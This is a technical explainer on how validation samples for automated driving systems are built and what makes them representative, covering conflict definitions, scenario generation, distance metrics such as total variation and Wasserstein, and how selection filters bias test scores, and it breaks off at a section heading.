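# Representative and Available Samples in Automated-Vehicle Safety Evaluation

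## Events, conflicts and what a validation sample is for

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle while the system is engaged, including steering, braking, watching the road and choosing what to do next. Nearly every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and times in which its designers intend it to drive. One company may have several ODDs. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two at Waymo, the American robotaxi operator. The service around Chandler, Arizona, covered roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, including roundabouts. The service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix covered roads with limits up to 30 mph, including light-rail crossings.

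A developer needs evidence of how an ADS behaves when a collision is close before letting it drive with nobody at the wheel. Much of that evidence comes from a validation sample, a set of recorded or simulated events on which the developer runs the system and counts the results. The sample may contain whatever recordings were available, a few events of each kind chosen to demonstrate the system, or events of each kind in the proportions found on the road. The same system can score well on one sample and badly on another, so what a good score proves depends on how the events were selected.

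### A conflict on a city street

On a street with two lanes in each direction, a delivery van in the kerb lane slows to let a pedestrian cross. The pedestrian walks past the front of the van into the next lane, where a car controlled by an ADS is approaching at 30 mph. Until then, the van has hidden the pedestrian and the car from each other.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, take their definition of a conflict from *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018), published by ISO, the international standards body. A conflict is any situation in which the paths of road users or objects lead to a crash or a road departure, to a need for evasive action, or to "an unsafe proximity between the conflict partners". This includes a car that skids off the road alone, and a cyclist who clears a junction just before a distracted driver goes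 through it. Most testing of automated driving concerns the narrower case that ISO calls a trajectory conflict, in which road users are on course to collide unless someone acts. "Conflict" on its own usually means a trajectory conflict.

The pedestrian is the initiator of the conflict, the road user who first does something surprising that another must act upon. The ADS car is the responder. Kusano and colleagues judge surprise against what road users normally do in such a place, so the roles are the same whether or not the ADS predicted what the pedestrian would do. The roles do not determine who is legally at fault, and they can change within a second or two. If the ADS car brakes hard and a taxi behind it has to brake as well, a second conflict begins, with the ADS car as initiator and the taxi as responder.

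How close the conflict comes to a crash depends on what ISO calls urgency, the deceleration the responder needs divided by the greatest deceleration it can achieve. Suppose the pedestrian sees the car and freezes. A car at speed *v* that starts braking at a distance *s* from a stationary person needs a deceleration of *v*²/2*s*. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), it needs 3.0 m/s² from 30 metres away. If dry tarmac allows 8 m/s², the urgency is about 0.37. From 15 metres, the car needs 6.0 m/s² and the urgency is 0.75. Closer than about 11 metres, the car can't stop in time even at full braking, so it has passed the point of no return. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², this point is 18 metres from the pedestrian, so a car that starts braking at 15 metres hits the pedestrian, although it would have stopped in time on the dry road.

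A near-crash is a conflict of high urgency that ends without contact. It has no agreed numerical threshold, and people who code events from video mostly judge it by eye. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) gives the rules used in a large American study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of some 3,400 drivers between 2010 and 2013. Under those rules, a near-crash requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre by somebody, no contact, and no premeditation. An event that calls for more than normal braking or steering, but nothing rapid, is a "crash-relevant conflict". A crash is any contact that measurably transfers kinetic energy, or any unplanned departure from the road. The study's coders sorted crashes into four levels, from those with an injury or an airbag deployment down to a tyre clipping the kerb on a tight turn. A count of "crashes" from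 such a source therefore includes many events that would never be reported to the police.

### Why developers select events

Serious conflicts are too rare for driving an ADS and waiting to be a practical way to find out how it deals with them. Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. By those figures, human drivers would have had roughly 58 such crashes, or one every 4.7 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would need about 15 months to drive far enough to expect one such crash at the human rate, and more than twenty years at the rate implied for Waymo's cars.

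Milder conflicts are more common, but any particular kind is still scarce. Hankey and colleagues found 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes of all kinds in 5.5 million trip files. Kusano and colleagues reviewed video of the pedestrian near-crashes in the same study and found 57 in which a pedestrian crossing the road was the initiator, or about one per 880,000 miles over almost 50 million miles of driving. Waymo's engineers had the same difficulty when preparing for San Francisco. Kusano and colleagues described conflicts with the ADS as responder as "exceedingly rare" in the driving data, so the engineers looked instead for conditions that might lead to conflicts, such as the density of pedestrians. They also had only several weeks to evaluate each new candidate version of the software.

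So developers use scenarios. A scenario is a described sequence of actions by road users in a road setting, which can serve as a test case. *Pedestrian walks out from behind a yielding vehicle* names a class of scenarios, and a concrete scenario fixes the speeds, the distances, the length of the vehicle and the state of the road. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) describes scenario-based development as the state of the art, and points out that a class usually contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, too many for tests on a proving ground or in traffic to cover sufficiently. Someone therefore has to choose which concrete scenarios to test.

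Near-crashes are an attractive source of data because they are more common than crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, found roughly 10 to 15 near-crashes for each crash. (In the larger study the ratio was under two to one, probably partly because so many of the crashes were kerb strikes.) Drivers had reacted in 95% of the near-crashes but only 66% of the crashes, so a set of near-crashes over-represents occasions when the driver was paying attention. When Guo and colleagues pooled near-crashes with crashes to estimate how dangerous a given factor was, the estimates were more precise but always lower than those from crashes alone.

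The kinds of conflict may also differ. The hidden pedestrian in front of the van is what American crash coders call a "multiple threat". Kusano and colleagues found this pattern in 24% of the near-crashes that pedestrians initiated, but in only about 1% of corresponding police-reported crashes. Such conflicts may seldom end in a crash, or police reports may not record the pattern; Kusano and colleagues do not decide between these explanations. Either way, a developer who collects near-crashes will test on the hidden pedestrian far more often than one who collects police reports.

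### Three ways to build a set of events

*Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment*, by Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues, sorts existing practice into three approaches. The paper covers forecasts of the benefit of a safety technology, whether a braking assistant or a full ADS. To make such a forecast, an analyst simulates a set of events without the technology (the baseline) and then simulates events with it (the treatment). The paper's account of how to build the baseline applies equally to a validation sample.

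Their approach A uses recorded events as they are. One French study of automatic emergency braking started from a database of every fatal road accident in France in 2011 and one in twenty of the injury accidents. It kept the cases in which the front of a car hit a pedestrian and the researchers knew or could reconstruct either the movements before impact or the impact speed. The great advantage of this approach is that every event really happened. But the database limits the number of events, and crash records are short, up to five seconds in one German collection. Recorded road users also don't react to what the ADS does. In a replay of the street example, the pedestrian walks the recorded path at the recorded pace, even if the ADS has slowed so early that a real person would have hurried across or stepped back.

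Approach B alters recorded events. The analyst might make the road wet, lengthen the van, or fill in missing data. German police reports, for example, describe who hit whom and where, but contain no speeds over time. One group of researchers used a more detailed accident database to assign three possible values each to driving speed, collision speed and deceleration. For an accident with two parties, this gives up to 3⁶ = 729 versions. The researchers kept those that still ended in a collision. Analysts can use these versions to test how sensitive the result is to speed. But as Wimmer and colleagues point out, the versions do not make the set more representative, because the number of original accidents stays the same.

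In approach C the events are synthetic. The analyst measures how speeds, gaps and braking are distributed in real traffic or real crashes and builds new events from those distributions. Sometimes a few events are enough. A European project on emergency braking for cyclists identified the five most common types of car-cyclist accident in six countries and designed track tests for the three most dominant. A study of pedestrian protection, however, simulated a pedestrian crossing a street 18 million times without the system and 100 million times with it, because most crossings end without an accident, in simulation as in real traffic. The analyst can generate as many events as needed, but they may not be realistic. They depend on a model of how drivers behave and an understanding of how crashes come about, and there is no original case against which to check an individual event.

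The realism of individual events is easy to confuse with the realism of their mix. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a generator of synthetic crashes and observes that a set of individually realistic crashes need not reflect the diversity of real conflicts. The generator is therefore also guided by the real-world distribution of crash types. Recordings can have the same problem. Every clip in a folder of dashcam footage may be genuine, yet the folder may have a mix of events found on no actual road. The French researchers also used recordings, but their database had weights that brought it into line with the national accident census. Knowing whether events are recorded, altered or synthetic is therefore not enough to tell whether their mix matches the road.

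### What the validation is meant to find out

Whether the mix has to match depends on the question. Suppose the ADS, in simulation, stops short of the pedestrian who came out from behind the van. This shows that the system can handle an event of this kind, at least at that speed and on that road surface, regardless of how often vans hide pedestrians in San Francisco. A failure would also be worth knowing about, even if such events are rare.

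Measuring how well the system handles each kind of event takes more than a single run. The developer needs many versions of the hidden-pedestrian scenario, with a sensible range of speeds and distances, and separate results for cyclists, turning cars and other cases. Waymo's 2022 programme took this approach, dividing more than 13,000 scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the ADS had to match or beat a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver on both collisions and serious injuries. The programme did not assign scenarios a probability of occurring on the road, and Kusano and colleagues state that it did not aim to estimate a crash rate. For such results, the developer does not need to know how common each group is relative to the others, but the mix of easy and hard versions within a group still affects its score.

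Regulators and the public tend to care most about how many crashes or injuries the system would prevent on real roads. Estimating this requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. A system that handles hidden pedestrians perfectly and turning cars poorly may prevent many crashes or very few, depending on which it meets more often. Kusano and colleagues cite two kinds of safety target from a draft ISO standard. A limit on hazardous behaviour per hour of driving also requires these frequencies, but a comparison with a competent driver in given scenarios can be made without them.

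A claim about real roads needs a target population, the full set of events it covers. A well-specified example from Wimmer and colleagues is rear-end crashes between cars approaching an intersection on urban roads in Europe in 2017. Analysts usually divide a target population into strata, classes of event that they treat separately, such as conflicts with crossing pedestrians. For each stratum they need the exposure, which is how often that kind of event occurs per mile, hour or trip. Exposure also varies by place. In Waymo's data, scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than around Chandler, so analysts cannot simply use one city's frequencies in a forecast for the other.

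A weight is the number of real-world events that one sampled event represents. Kusano and colleagues analyzed the US government's sample of police-reported crashes for 2016 to 2020, looking at urban roads without snow or ice and with speed limits up to 45 mph. The 91,570 sampled crashes with minor injuries or none represented about 12.4 million real crashes, an average of 135 each. Another 11,215 sampled crashes involved a death or an incapacitating injury and represented about 282,000 real crashes, or about 25 each. Severe crashes thus made up 11% of the sampled cases but only 2% of the crashes those cases represented. Testing an ADS on the unweighted cases would therefore expose it to a much higher share of severe crashes than occurs in reality.

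No national register provides such weights for conflicts that end without a crash, and the frequencies of these conflicts may be uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) addresses cases where real-world data are too sparse to determine the target distribution precisely. Its method treats that distribution as uncertain and includes the uncertainty when measuring how well a set of scenarios matches it.

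## What it means for a sample to be representative

Statisticians have disagreed since 1895 about what makes a sample representative. That year Anders Kiær, a Norwegian who had been running sample surveys for some fifteen years, told the International Statistical Institute that a survey need not count everyone. According to *The First Controversy*, a history published by Statistics Canada, he asked only that the surveyor choose the sample carefully, so that it reflected the population in miniature. He called this the "representative method".

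Neyman (1934) compared two ways of choosing a sample. In random sampling, chance decides which members of the population enter the sample. In purposive selection, the surveyor picks members so that the sample matches the population on features already known. *Sample survey theory and methods* credits Neyman with showing that random sampling within strata was preferable to the balanced samples then in use.

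The older senses of the word still survived. Two American statisticians, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, wrote four papers about them. *Representative Sampling, III* (1979) covers the statistical literature of their time, and *Representative Sampling, IV* (1980) covers the history of the idea from 1895 to 1939. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) summarizes the six uses that Kruskal and Mosteller found. "Representative" can be unsupported praise for the data or a placeholder for a sampling method that the author specifies later. It can also mean a miniature of the population, a typical case, coverage of the population's variety, or the absence of selective forces. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) groups the word with "fair" and "biased" as useful, intuitive and hard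 to define.

### Four samples from one city

In a hypothetical city, 85% of conflicts are between vehicles, 10% involve a cyclist and 5% involve a pedestrian. A miniature of 100 conflicts from this city would contain 85 between vehicles, 10 with a cyclist and 5 with a pedestrian. Coverage requires only that every relevant class appear, so three conflicts would be enough, one of each kind. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call the miniature "the model train set" and coverage "Noah's Ark". A typical case is a single ordinary event that stands for its class, such as a car braking ahead at a common speed. Track tests built on the most common types of accident are representative in this sense.

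The absence of selective forces depends on how the sample was obtained, regardless of what it contains. The surest way to achieve it is a known chance procedure, such as listing every conflict in the city in a year and drawing 20 with a random number generator, so that each conflict has a known probability of selection. The sample may still look nothing like the city. If 5% of conflicts involve pedestrians, a random draw of 20 includes none of them 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). An engineer could instead pick 17 vehicle conflicts, two with cyclists and one with a pedestrian, choosing in each class the ones that the ADS handles best. That sample would be a perfect miniature of the city by road user, but worthless as evidence of how the system performs there.

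*Sample representation in the social sciences* defends the purposive idea that balance on all relevant features, rather than selection by chance, makes a sample representative. Balancing all of them is difficult. In a conflict with a pedestrian, the relevant features include speed, distance, the road surface, whether a parked van blocked the view, and probably others that nobody has listed. A chance draw balances the unlisted features too, on average and more closely as the sample grows. That seems a good reason to prefer a chance draw where possible, but it requires a list of events to draw from, and conflicts that end without a crash are rarely listed. A German federal research project, described in *Konzept zu statistisch repräsentativen Verkehrsbeobachtungen*, set out to design statistically representative traffic observations that could be used to assess automated driving, starting from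 the methods of observational surveys.

The senses of "representative" can also be combined. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts in the United States that deliberately surveyed extra Black, Hispanic and young adult respondents, which helps coverage. The researchers then weighted the answers so that the weighted sample was again a miniature of the civilian population.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles, also defines representative data. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* quotes its two requirements: the data's distribution "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured", and the data are "free of biases". The first requirement describes a miniature, and the second is close to the absence of selective forces.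 The definition does not include coverage, and the specification lists the closest concept, completeness, as a separate property of data.

Kruskal and Mosteller urged authors to use more specific expressions than "representative", which is good advice for validating an ADS. The word is clearest when it describes a sample whose mix matches the target population, or one that an analyst can weight to match using known selection probabilities or population shares. A sample that includes every kind of case can instead be said to have coverage, and an ordinary example can be called typical.

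### The target population is a choice

A sample can match one population and not another, so "representative" means little until someone names the population. Even for one ADS in one city, there are several possible populations.

A sample can be representative of all driving, counted in miles or hours. Such a sample consists almost entirely of uneventful driving, so it can show whether an ADS keeps its lane and brakes smoothly, but it contains very little information about collisions.

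The other candidates are all conflicts, all crashes, and all crashes with a serious injury. Suppose that the imaginary city has 100,000 conflicts a year. Suppose also that 4% of the conflicts between vehicles end in a crash, against 5% of those with cyclists and 6% of those with pedestrians, and that a serious injury follows in 1%, 10% and 20% of these crashes respectively. The mix then changes from one population to the next:

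| Other road user | All conflicts | All crashes | Crashes with a serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 85,000 (85%) | 3,400 (81%) | 34 (24%) |
| Cyclist | 10,000 (10%) | 500 (12%) | 50 (35%) |
| Pedestrian | 5,000 (5%) | 300 (7%) | 60 (42%) |

Pedestrians are involved in one in twenty conflicts but about two-fifths of serious-injury crashes. A developer who wants to claim fewer serious injuries needs a sample that matches the mix of serious-injury crashes, while an insurer who pays mostly for minor vehicle damage would want one that matches crashes overall. The mix can also shift within a single class of road user. For example, pedestrians hidden by a yielding vehicle account for a far larger share of near-crashes than of police-reported crashes.

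The population also has to be limited by place and conditions. ISO 34503 distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions an ADS is designed for, from the target operational domain, the real-world conditions it may meet. Each can include conditions that the other doesn't. A system designed for heavy rain may operate in a desert city where it seldom rains, and one that isn't designed for snow may operate in a city that gets some every winter. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, by Robab Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, compares scenarios only with the overlap of the two domains.

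Even for a defined population such as "the roads of Germany", whether a sample is representative depends on which conditions are compared. Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein (2022), in *Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance*, proposed checking recorded driving against outside sources on weather, road parameters and road users. Hiller (2024), in *Representativeness Analysis of Driving Data*, developed a framework of this kind that uses OpenStreetMap maps and German weather service records as its reference. Algorithms match each recorded drive to the map and look up the weather at the time. The framework then compares the recorded drives with the reference data on the shares of single conditions, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, or of combinations, such as that limit on a two-lane motorway in rain.

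Hiller builds separate references from road length, traffic volume and accidents. A quiet country lane counts for its full length in a reference based on distance, for very little in one based on traffic, and perhaps for somewhat more in one based on accidents. The same recordings could therefore contain too many country lanes by one reference and too few by another. Once the analyst has chosen a reference, the framework calculates how many more kilometres the test drivers need to record, and under which conditions, to balance the data.

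In *Global-optimale, datengetriebene Applikation längs- und querführender Fahrfunktionen*, a thesis on tuning driver assistance and automated driving functions, Langner (2025) concludes that any road-test programme a manufacturer can afford yields a biased sample of road traffic as a whole. Langner's remedy starts by defining the population, so that the analyst can then weight the recorded drives to match it.

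### Total variation distance

With a target population and a list of classes, the mismatch becomes a number. The simplest measure is the total variation distance. If *p*ᵢ is the share of class *i* in the sample and *q*ᵢ its share in the population, then

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. It equals the largest difference between the two mixes in the share of any class or group of classes. It is also the fraction of the sample that would have to be replaced with events of other classes to make the mixes equal.

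A validation sample might contain equal shares of vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian conflicts. In the imaginary city, those shares are 85%, 10% and 5%, so the differences are 0.517, 0.233 and 0.283. Half their sum is the distance between the sample and the city's conflicts, about 0.52, which means that just over half the sample would have to change class to match the city. The distance is 0.48 for all crashes and only 0.10 for crashes with a serious injury. The equal sample is thus a very poor miniature of the city's conflicts but a fairly good one of its serious-injury crashes, at least by kind of road user.

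The distance also depends on the classes. If the analyst distinguishes only cyclists from everyone else, the same sample's distance from the city's conflicts drops from 0.52 to 0.23. Merging classes can lower the distance but never raise it, so a very small distance computed with coarse classes is weak evidence of a match.

### Comparing generated scenarios with recordings

Speeds, gaps and decelerations are continuous, so sorting them into a few classes loses detail. Comparing them one at a time can miss differences in how they combine. Suppose that on the road, half the cars drive fast and leave long gaps, while the other half drive slowly and leave short ones. A generator of synthetic scenarios instead makes half the cars fast with short gaps and half slow with long gaps. The speeds and gaps each match those on the road perfectly, but none of the generated combinations occurs there, and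 the fast cars with short gaps are much more dangerous than either real combination.

de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, designed a measure that takes such combinations into account. Their data came from a single instrumented car in which 20 drivers followed a prescribed route, mostly on motorways. The 63 hours of recordings contained 1,150 occasions on which the car in front slowed down and 289 on which another car cut in. The researchers described each braking scenario by 53 numbers: the acceleration of the car in front at 50 moments, its initial speed, the initial time gap and the duration. A singular value decomposition, which finds the combinations of numbers along which the scenarios vary most, reduced these to four while keeping 90% of the variation. The researchers then estimated the joint distribution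 of the four and drew 10,000 new scenarios from it.

Their metric uses the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each set of scenarios is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work that would reshape one pile into the other, where moving more earth or moving it further costs more. On this measure alone, a generator could do very well by simply repeating the recordings. To prevent this, the researchers set aside a fifth of the recordings as a test set *Z* and used the rest, the training set *X*, to generate a set *G*. The score is

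*M* = *W*(*Z*, *G*) + *β* [*W*(*Z*, *G*) − *W*(*X*, *G*)],

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance and lower scores are better. The term in brackets is a penalty for copying. It grows when the generated scenarios are closer to the recordings that produced them than to the recordings that the researchers had set aside.

For braking, the generated scenarios scored 0.843 and replayed training recordings scored 0.967 (lower is better). Versions that forced the lead car's speed into a fixed, smooth curve did much worse, scoring 2.31 or more. For cut-ins, which had only 231 training recordings, the distribution the researchers assumed for the reduced set of numbers made little difference.

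de Gelder and colleagues also checked the metric itself. The true distribution of traffic is unknown, so they treated one estimated distribution as the truth and measured distances to a large sample from it. For cut-ins, the penalty raised the correlation between the score and this "true" distance from 0.824 to 0.987. For braking scenarios it rose from 0.974 to 0.992. A weight *β* of about 0.25 worked best, though the researchers do not know why.

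The metric assesses one category of scenario at a time. Generated braking scenarios and generated cut-ins could both score well even if a developer combined them in equal numbers, when cut-ins made up only a fifth of the two categories in the recordings. A good score also applies only to the traffic on that one route, with those 20 drivers, and cannot show whether the route resembles the roads on which an ADS will operate.

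### When the road mix is uncertain

A distance calculated from a small set of road data reflects that set's chance features. Small samples also make hypothesis tests less reliable. *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, guidance from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) on testing whether a catalogue of scenarios is representative, warns that the result depends on the test's statistical power. With few observations from the road, a poor catalogue may pass because the data are too sparse to reveal how it differs from real traffic.

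Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead estimate the road mix with a Bayesian method and return a range of distances. The analyst begins with an assumed share *y*ᵢ for each class, taken from traffic surveys, for example, or from expert judgement. The analyst also chooses a prior strength *n*₀, the number of observations that this assumption is worth. After *n* observations on the road, of which *k*ᵢ fall in class *i*, the estimated share is

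*θ*ᵢ = (*n*₀*y*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

The analyst repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest plausible values of *n*₀ and reports both distances. In the imaginary city, an analyst with no prior knowledge might assume that each kind of road user accounts for one third of conflicts and let *n*₀ range from 5 to 20. If 100 observed conflicts split 85, 10 and 5, the distance of the equal sample from the estimated road mix is between 0.43 and 0.49. With 1,000 conflicts in the same proportions, it is between 0.507 and 0.514. The range narrows because the assumption matters less as road data accumulate.

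The paper's example has 32 categories, formed from five factors with two values each: clear or adverse weather, motorway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speeds up to or above 50 km/h. The researchers generated a suite of 1,600 scenarios and deliberately gave harder conditions extra weight, for instance multiplying adverse weather by 1.4 and urban roads by 1.3. The total variation distance was between 0.00114 and 0.00452 for *n*₀ between 5 and 20, and 0.00227 at *n*₀ = 10. The researchers describe the suite as "highly representative" of the inferred conditions.

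These distances are surprisingly small for a suite with so much deliberate oversampling. The paper lists no separate counts of road observations, and its distances at prior strengths of 5, 10 and 20 grow in proportion to *n*₀/(*n*₀ + 1,600). The formula produces this pattern if the suite's own 1,600 scenarios also serve as the road data. The example would then mostly compare the suite with itself, although the published inputs would give even smaller distances than those reported, so some detail of the calculation is unclear. Comparing the suite directly with the assumed road mix, using the paper's tables, gives a distance of about 0.11, which is a more believable measure of how far the oversampling moved the suite. The example illustrates the calculation but is poor evidence that a suite built this way matches real roads. The researchers note that a suite and its reference often come from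 the same limited data, and that treating them as independent can hide shared biases.

The interval also covers less uncertainty than the name "uncertainty-aware" might suggest. In the example, it reflects only the choice of prior strength, because the researchers compare the suite with the average estimate of the road mix. It leaves out chance variation in the road data. If five of 100 observed conflicts involve pedestrians, the true share could reasonably be anything from about 2% to 11%. The method produces a full distribution for each share, so an analyst could report this uncertainty too.

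### What a close match can miss

None of the five factors in the Warwick example describes what another road user does. Two suites of 1,600 scenarios could have identical counts for weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, and so be equally far from the road mix, even if one contained only cars braking ahead and the other only pedestrians stepping out from behind a van. The factors don't describe severity either, so a suite can contain the right share of rainy urban nights and still consist entirely of conflicts that an ordinary driver would resolve with gentle braking. A suite that matches the road mix is representative only in the features compared and, at most, in others closely tied to them.

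Dividing scenarios by every relevant feature can leave too few in each category. Adding ten types of conflict and three levels of severity would turn the 32 categories into 960, with an average of fewer than two scenarios each in a suite of 1,600. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe the same problem in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could balance the people in it by only one demographic attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures in each group. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also point out that it is easier to show that a sample is not representative than to prove that it is. One badly mismatched feature is enough to reject a claim that a sample is representative, but a sample that matches on twenty features may still differ on another.

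Even when a rare class is on the list, a sample can omit it and still have a small total variation distance. One sample might have 80% vehicle conflicts, 10% cyclist conflicts and 10% pedestrian conflicts, and another might have 90% vehicle conflicts, 10% cyclist conflicts and no pedestrian conflicts. Both have a total variation distance of 0.05 from the imaginary city's conflicts, which looks like a close match. But the second sample contains no information about how the ADS treats pedestrians, who are involved in 42% of the city's crashes with a serious injury. Omitting a class that makes up 0.2% of conflicts can produce a distance of only 0.002, less than the Warwick researchers reported at *n*₀ = 10. Indices of coverage, which count the classes that appear at all, would show that a class is missing.

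Generating more scenarios does not necessarily supply the dangerous cases missing from recorded traffic. de Gelder and colleagues warn that if the recordings contain no emergency braking or reckless cut-ins, their method is unlikely to produce any, even with sampling that focuses on dangerous cases. Their average braking scenario began with a deceleration of about 0.4 m/s² and ended at about 0.8 m/s², roughly a tenth of what a car can achieve on dry tarmac. A generator could reproduce such traffic accurately and still rarely require an ADS to avoid a collision.

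## Samples made of whatever events are available

A developer who needs real emergencies usually starts with existing recordings. An availability sample consists of events that somebody happened to record and that were usable and at hand when testing began. Nobody knows how likely each conflict on the road was to be included. The chances are seldom equal, because conflicts pass through several filters before reaching the test set, and each filter lets some kinds through more easily than others.

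### From the street to the test set

Suppose a car turning right cuts across a cycle lane, and a cyclist swerves to avoid it. There will be no record of the conflict unless a camera covers the junction or the car or the cyclist carries recording equipment.

Camera location can strongly affect which conflicts a sample contains. In *AgenticConflictLens*, Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches long traffic-camera videos for conflicts. They used 60 hours of video from five junctions in Bellevue, near Seattle, and 36 hours from three junctions in New York. Human annotators found about two conflicts an hour in Bellevue and 28 an hour in New York. New York supplied 38% of the hours but 89% of the conflicts, so a sample pooled from the two cities would mostly describe the three New York junctions.

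Instrumented cars go wherever their drivers take them, so the sample depends on who the drivers are. SHRP 2, the American study of volunteer drivers that Hankey and colleagues described, is still a standard source of near-crashes. In *Naturalistic Driving Study* (2015), Antin, Stulce and colleagues compared its drivers with national data. Most American drivers are in the middle age groups, but SHRP 2 recruited extra young and old drivers because its main purpose was to study how crash risk varies with characteristics such as age, which requires enough drivers of every age. The report, published by the National Academies, includes guidance on weighting the data for comparisons with the US population. Weighting by age does not remove other differences, however. People who agree to drive with cameras in the car may be more careful than others of the same age, or may drive on different roads.

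Once a camera has recorded the conflict, somebody has to find it among many hours of uneventful driving. Olleja (2024), in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, describes the usual procedure. Software flags moments when the instrumented car brakes harshly or another vehicle gets unusually close, drivers can press a button to mark an event, and expert annotators review and classify the results. If the instrumented car is the one turning, this procedure could miss the cyclist's swerve. A driver who never saw the cyclist would not have braked or pressed the button, and the car's sensors may not have detected a bicycle approaching from behind. The procedure is therefore likely to miss some of the conflicts that the driver also missed, which would be among the more useful ones for testing an ADS.

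The choice of trigger can also affect the apparent mix of road users on the same street. Khalili and colleagues first searched the New York videos using a fixed distance threshold for each pair of road-user types, then using thresholds that adapted to closing speed, angle of approach, crowding and visibility. The adaptive thresholds increased the number of candidate conflicts by 47% to 49% at each of the three junctions, with the largest relative increase in encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. Some of these candidates may not have been true conflicts.

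This makes it hard to accept the claim in *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) that the uneven numbers of each kind of conflict in driving datasets reflect "true event frequency rather than collection bias". SCOUT is a tool, developed at Stanford University and the automated-vehicle company Nuro, for checking which kinds of conflict a driving dataset contains. Its developers cut ten-second clips from camera footage wherever other sensors on the vehicle indicated an "interesting" event, based on quantities such as deceleration and distance to collision. The claim would be right only if the sensors flagged every kind of conflict with about the same probability, and the New York comparison suggests that they may not.

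For crashes, the trigger is often a call to the police. Minor crashes are the most likely to go unreported, though nobody can count unreported crashes directly. Olleja cites earlier research showing that crash databases overrepresent severe crashes, mainly because of how investigators select cases. Even moderate under-reporting can have a large effect. In the previous section's imaginary city, 144 of the 4,200 crashes a year (3.4%) cause a serious injury. If the police record all of those but only half of the rest, serious-injury crashes make up 6.6% of the records, nearly double their true share.

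Finally, the owner of the recording has to release it. The Bellevue videos are public, but the New York videos belong to the city's transport department and are restricted. Outside researchers could therefore reuse only 119 of the 1,127 annotated conflicts, all from the quieter city. A company that records its own vehicles may have a further reason to be selective, since some recordings show its product performing badly.

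### How selection changes the score

The effect of all these filters on a test score depends on one relationship. Let *y*ᵢ be the outcome of conflict *i*, equal to 1 if the ADS avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't, and let *π*ᵢ be the chance that conflict *i* passes every filter. The bias of the sample mean, meaning its expected distance from the true average over all conflicts, is approximately

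bias = Cov(*π*, *y*) / *π̄*,

where *π̄* is the average selection chance. The covariance is positive if the conflicts that the ADS handles well are more likely to reach the sample, and negative if they are less likely to. If every conflict has the same chance the covariance is zero, and so is the bias, however small the chance may be.

Suppose 1,000 conflicts occur on a city's roads. The ADS would avoid a collision in 99% of the 800 mild conflicts and 60% of the 200 severe ones, so its true avoidance rate is about 91%. Cameras and triggers capture 5% of the mild conflicts and 50% of the severe ones. Of the recorded conflicts, engineers can reconstruct the road users' movements in 90% of the mild ones but only 20% of the severe ones, perhaps because sensors track hard braking and swerving less accurately.

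| Stage | Mild conflicts | Severe conflicts | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 800 | 200 | 91% |
| Recorded | 40 | 100 | 71% |
| Reconstructed | 36 | 20 | 85% |

For the recorded conflicts, the average selection chance is 0.14 and the covariance is −0.028, so the bias is −0.20. This accounts for the fall from 91% to 71%. Reconstruction then removes four-fifths of the recorded severe conflicts. This brings the score back up to 85%, but only because two large distortions partly cancel.

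The bias could also be positive. If engineers could reconstruct 5% of the recorded severe conflicts, the sample would contain 36 mild conflicts and five severe ones, and the ADS would score 94%. The score is too high whenever they can reconstruct fewer than 9% of the severe conflicts. Knowing that a sample came from near-crashes, or that a trigger favoured hard braking, is therefore not enough to tell whether its score is too low or too high.

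The covariance also depends on the outcomes of the particular ADS, so the same sample can give a biased score for one system and an accurate score for another. A system that avoided 91% of collisions in both classes would score 91% at every stage. Comparisons between systems can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a rival avoids 95% of collisions in mild conflicts and 70% in severe ones. On the road it avoids 90% overall, compared with 91% for the original system. But it scores higher than the original among both the recorded conflicts (77% to 71%) and the reconstructed ones (86% to 85%). A developer who used either sample to choose between them would pick the rival, which has more collisions on the road.

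### Why more recordings do not help

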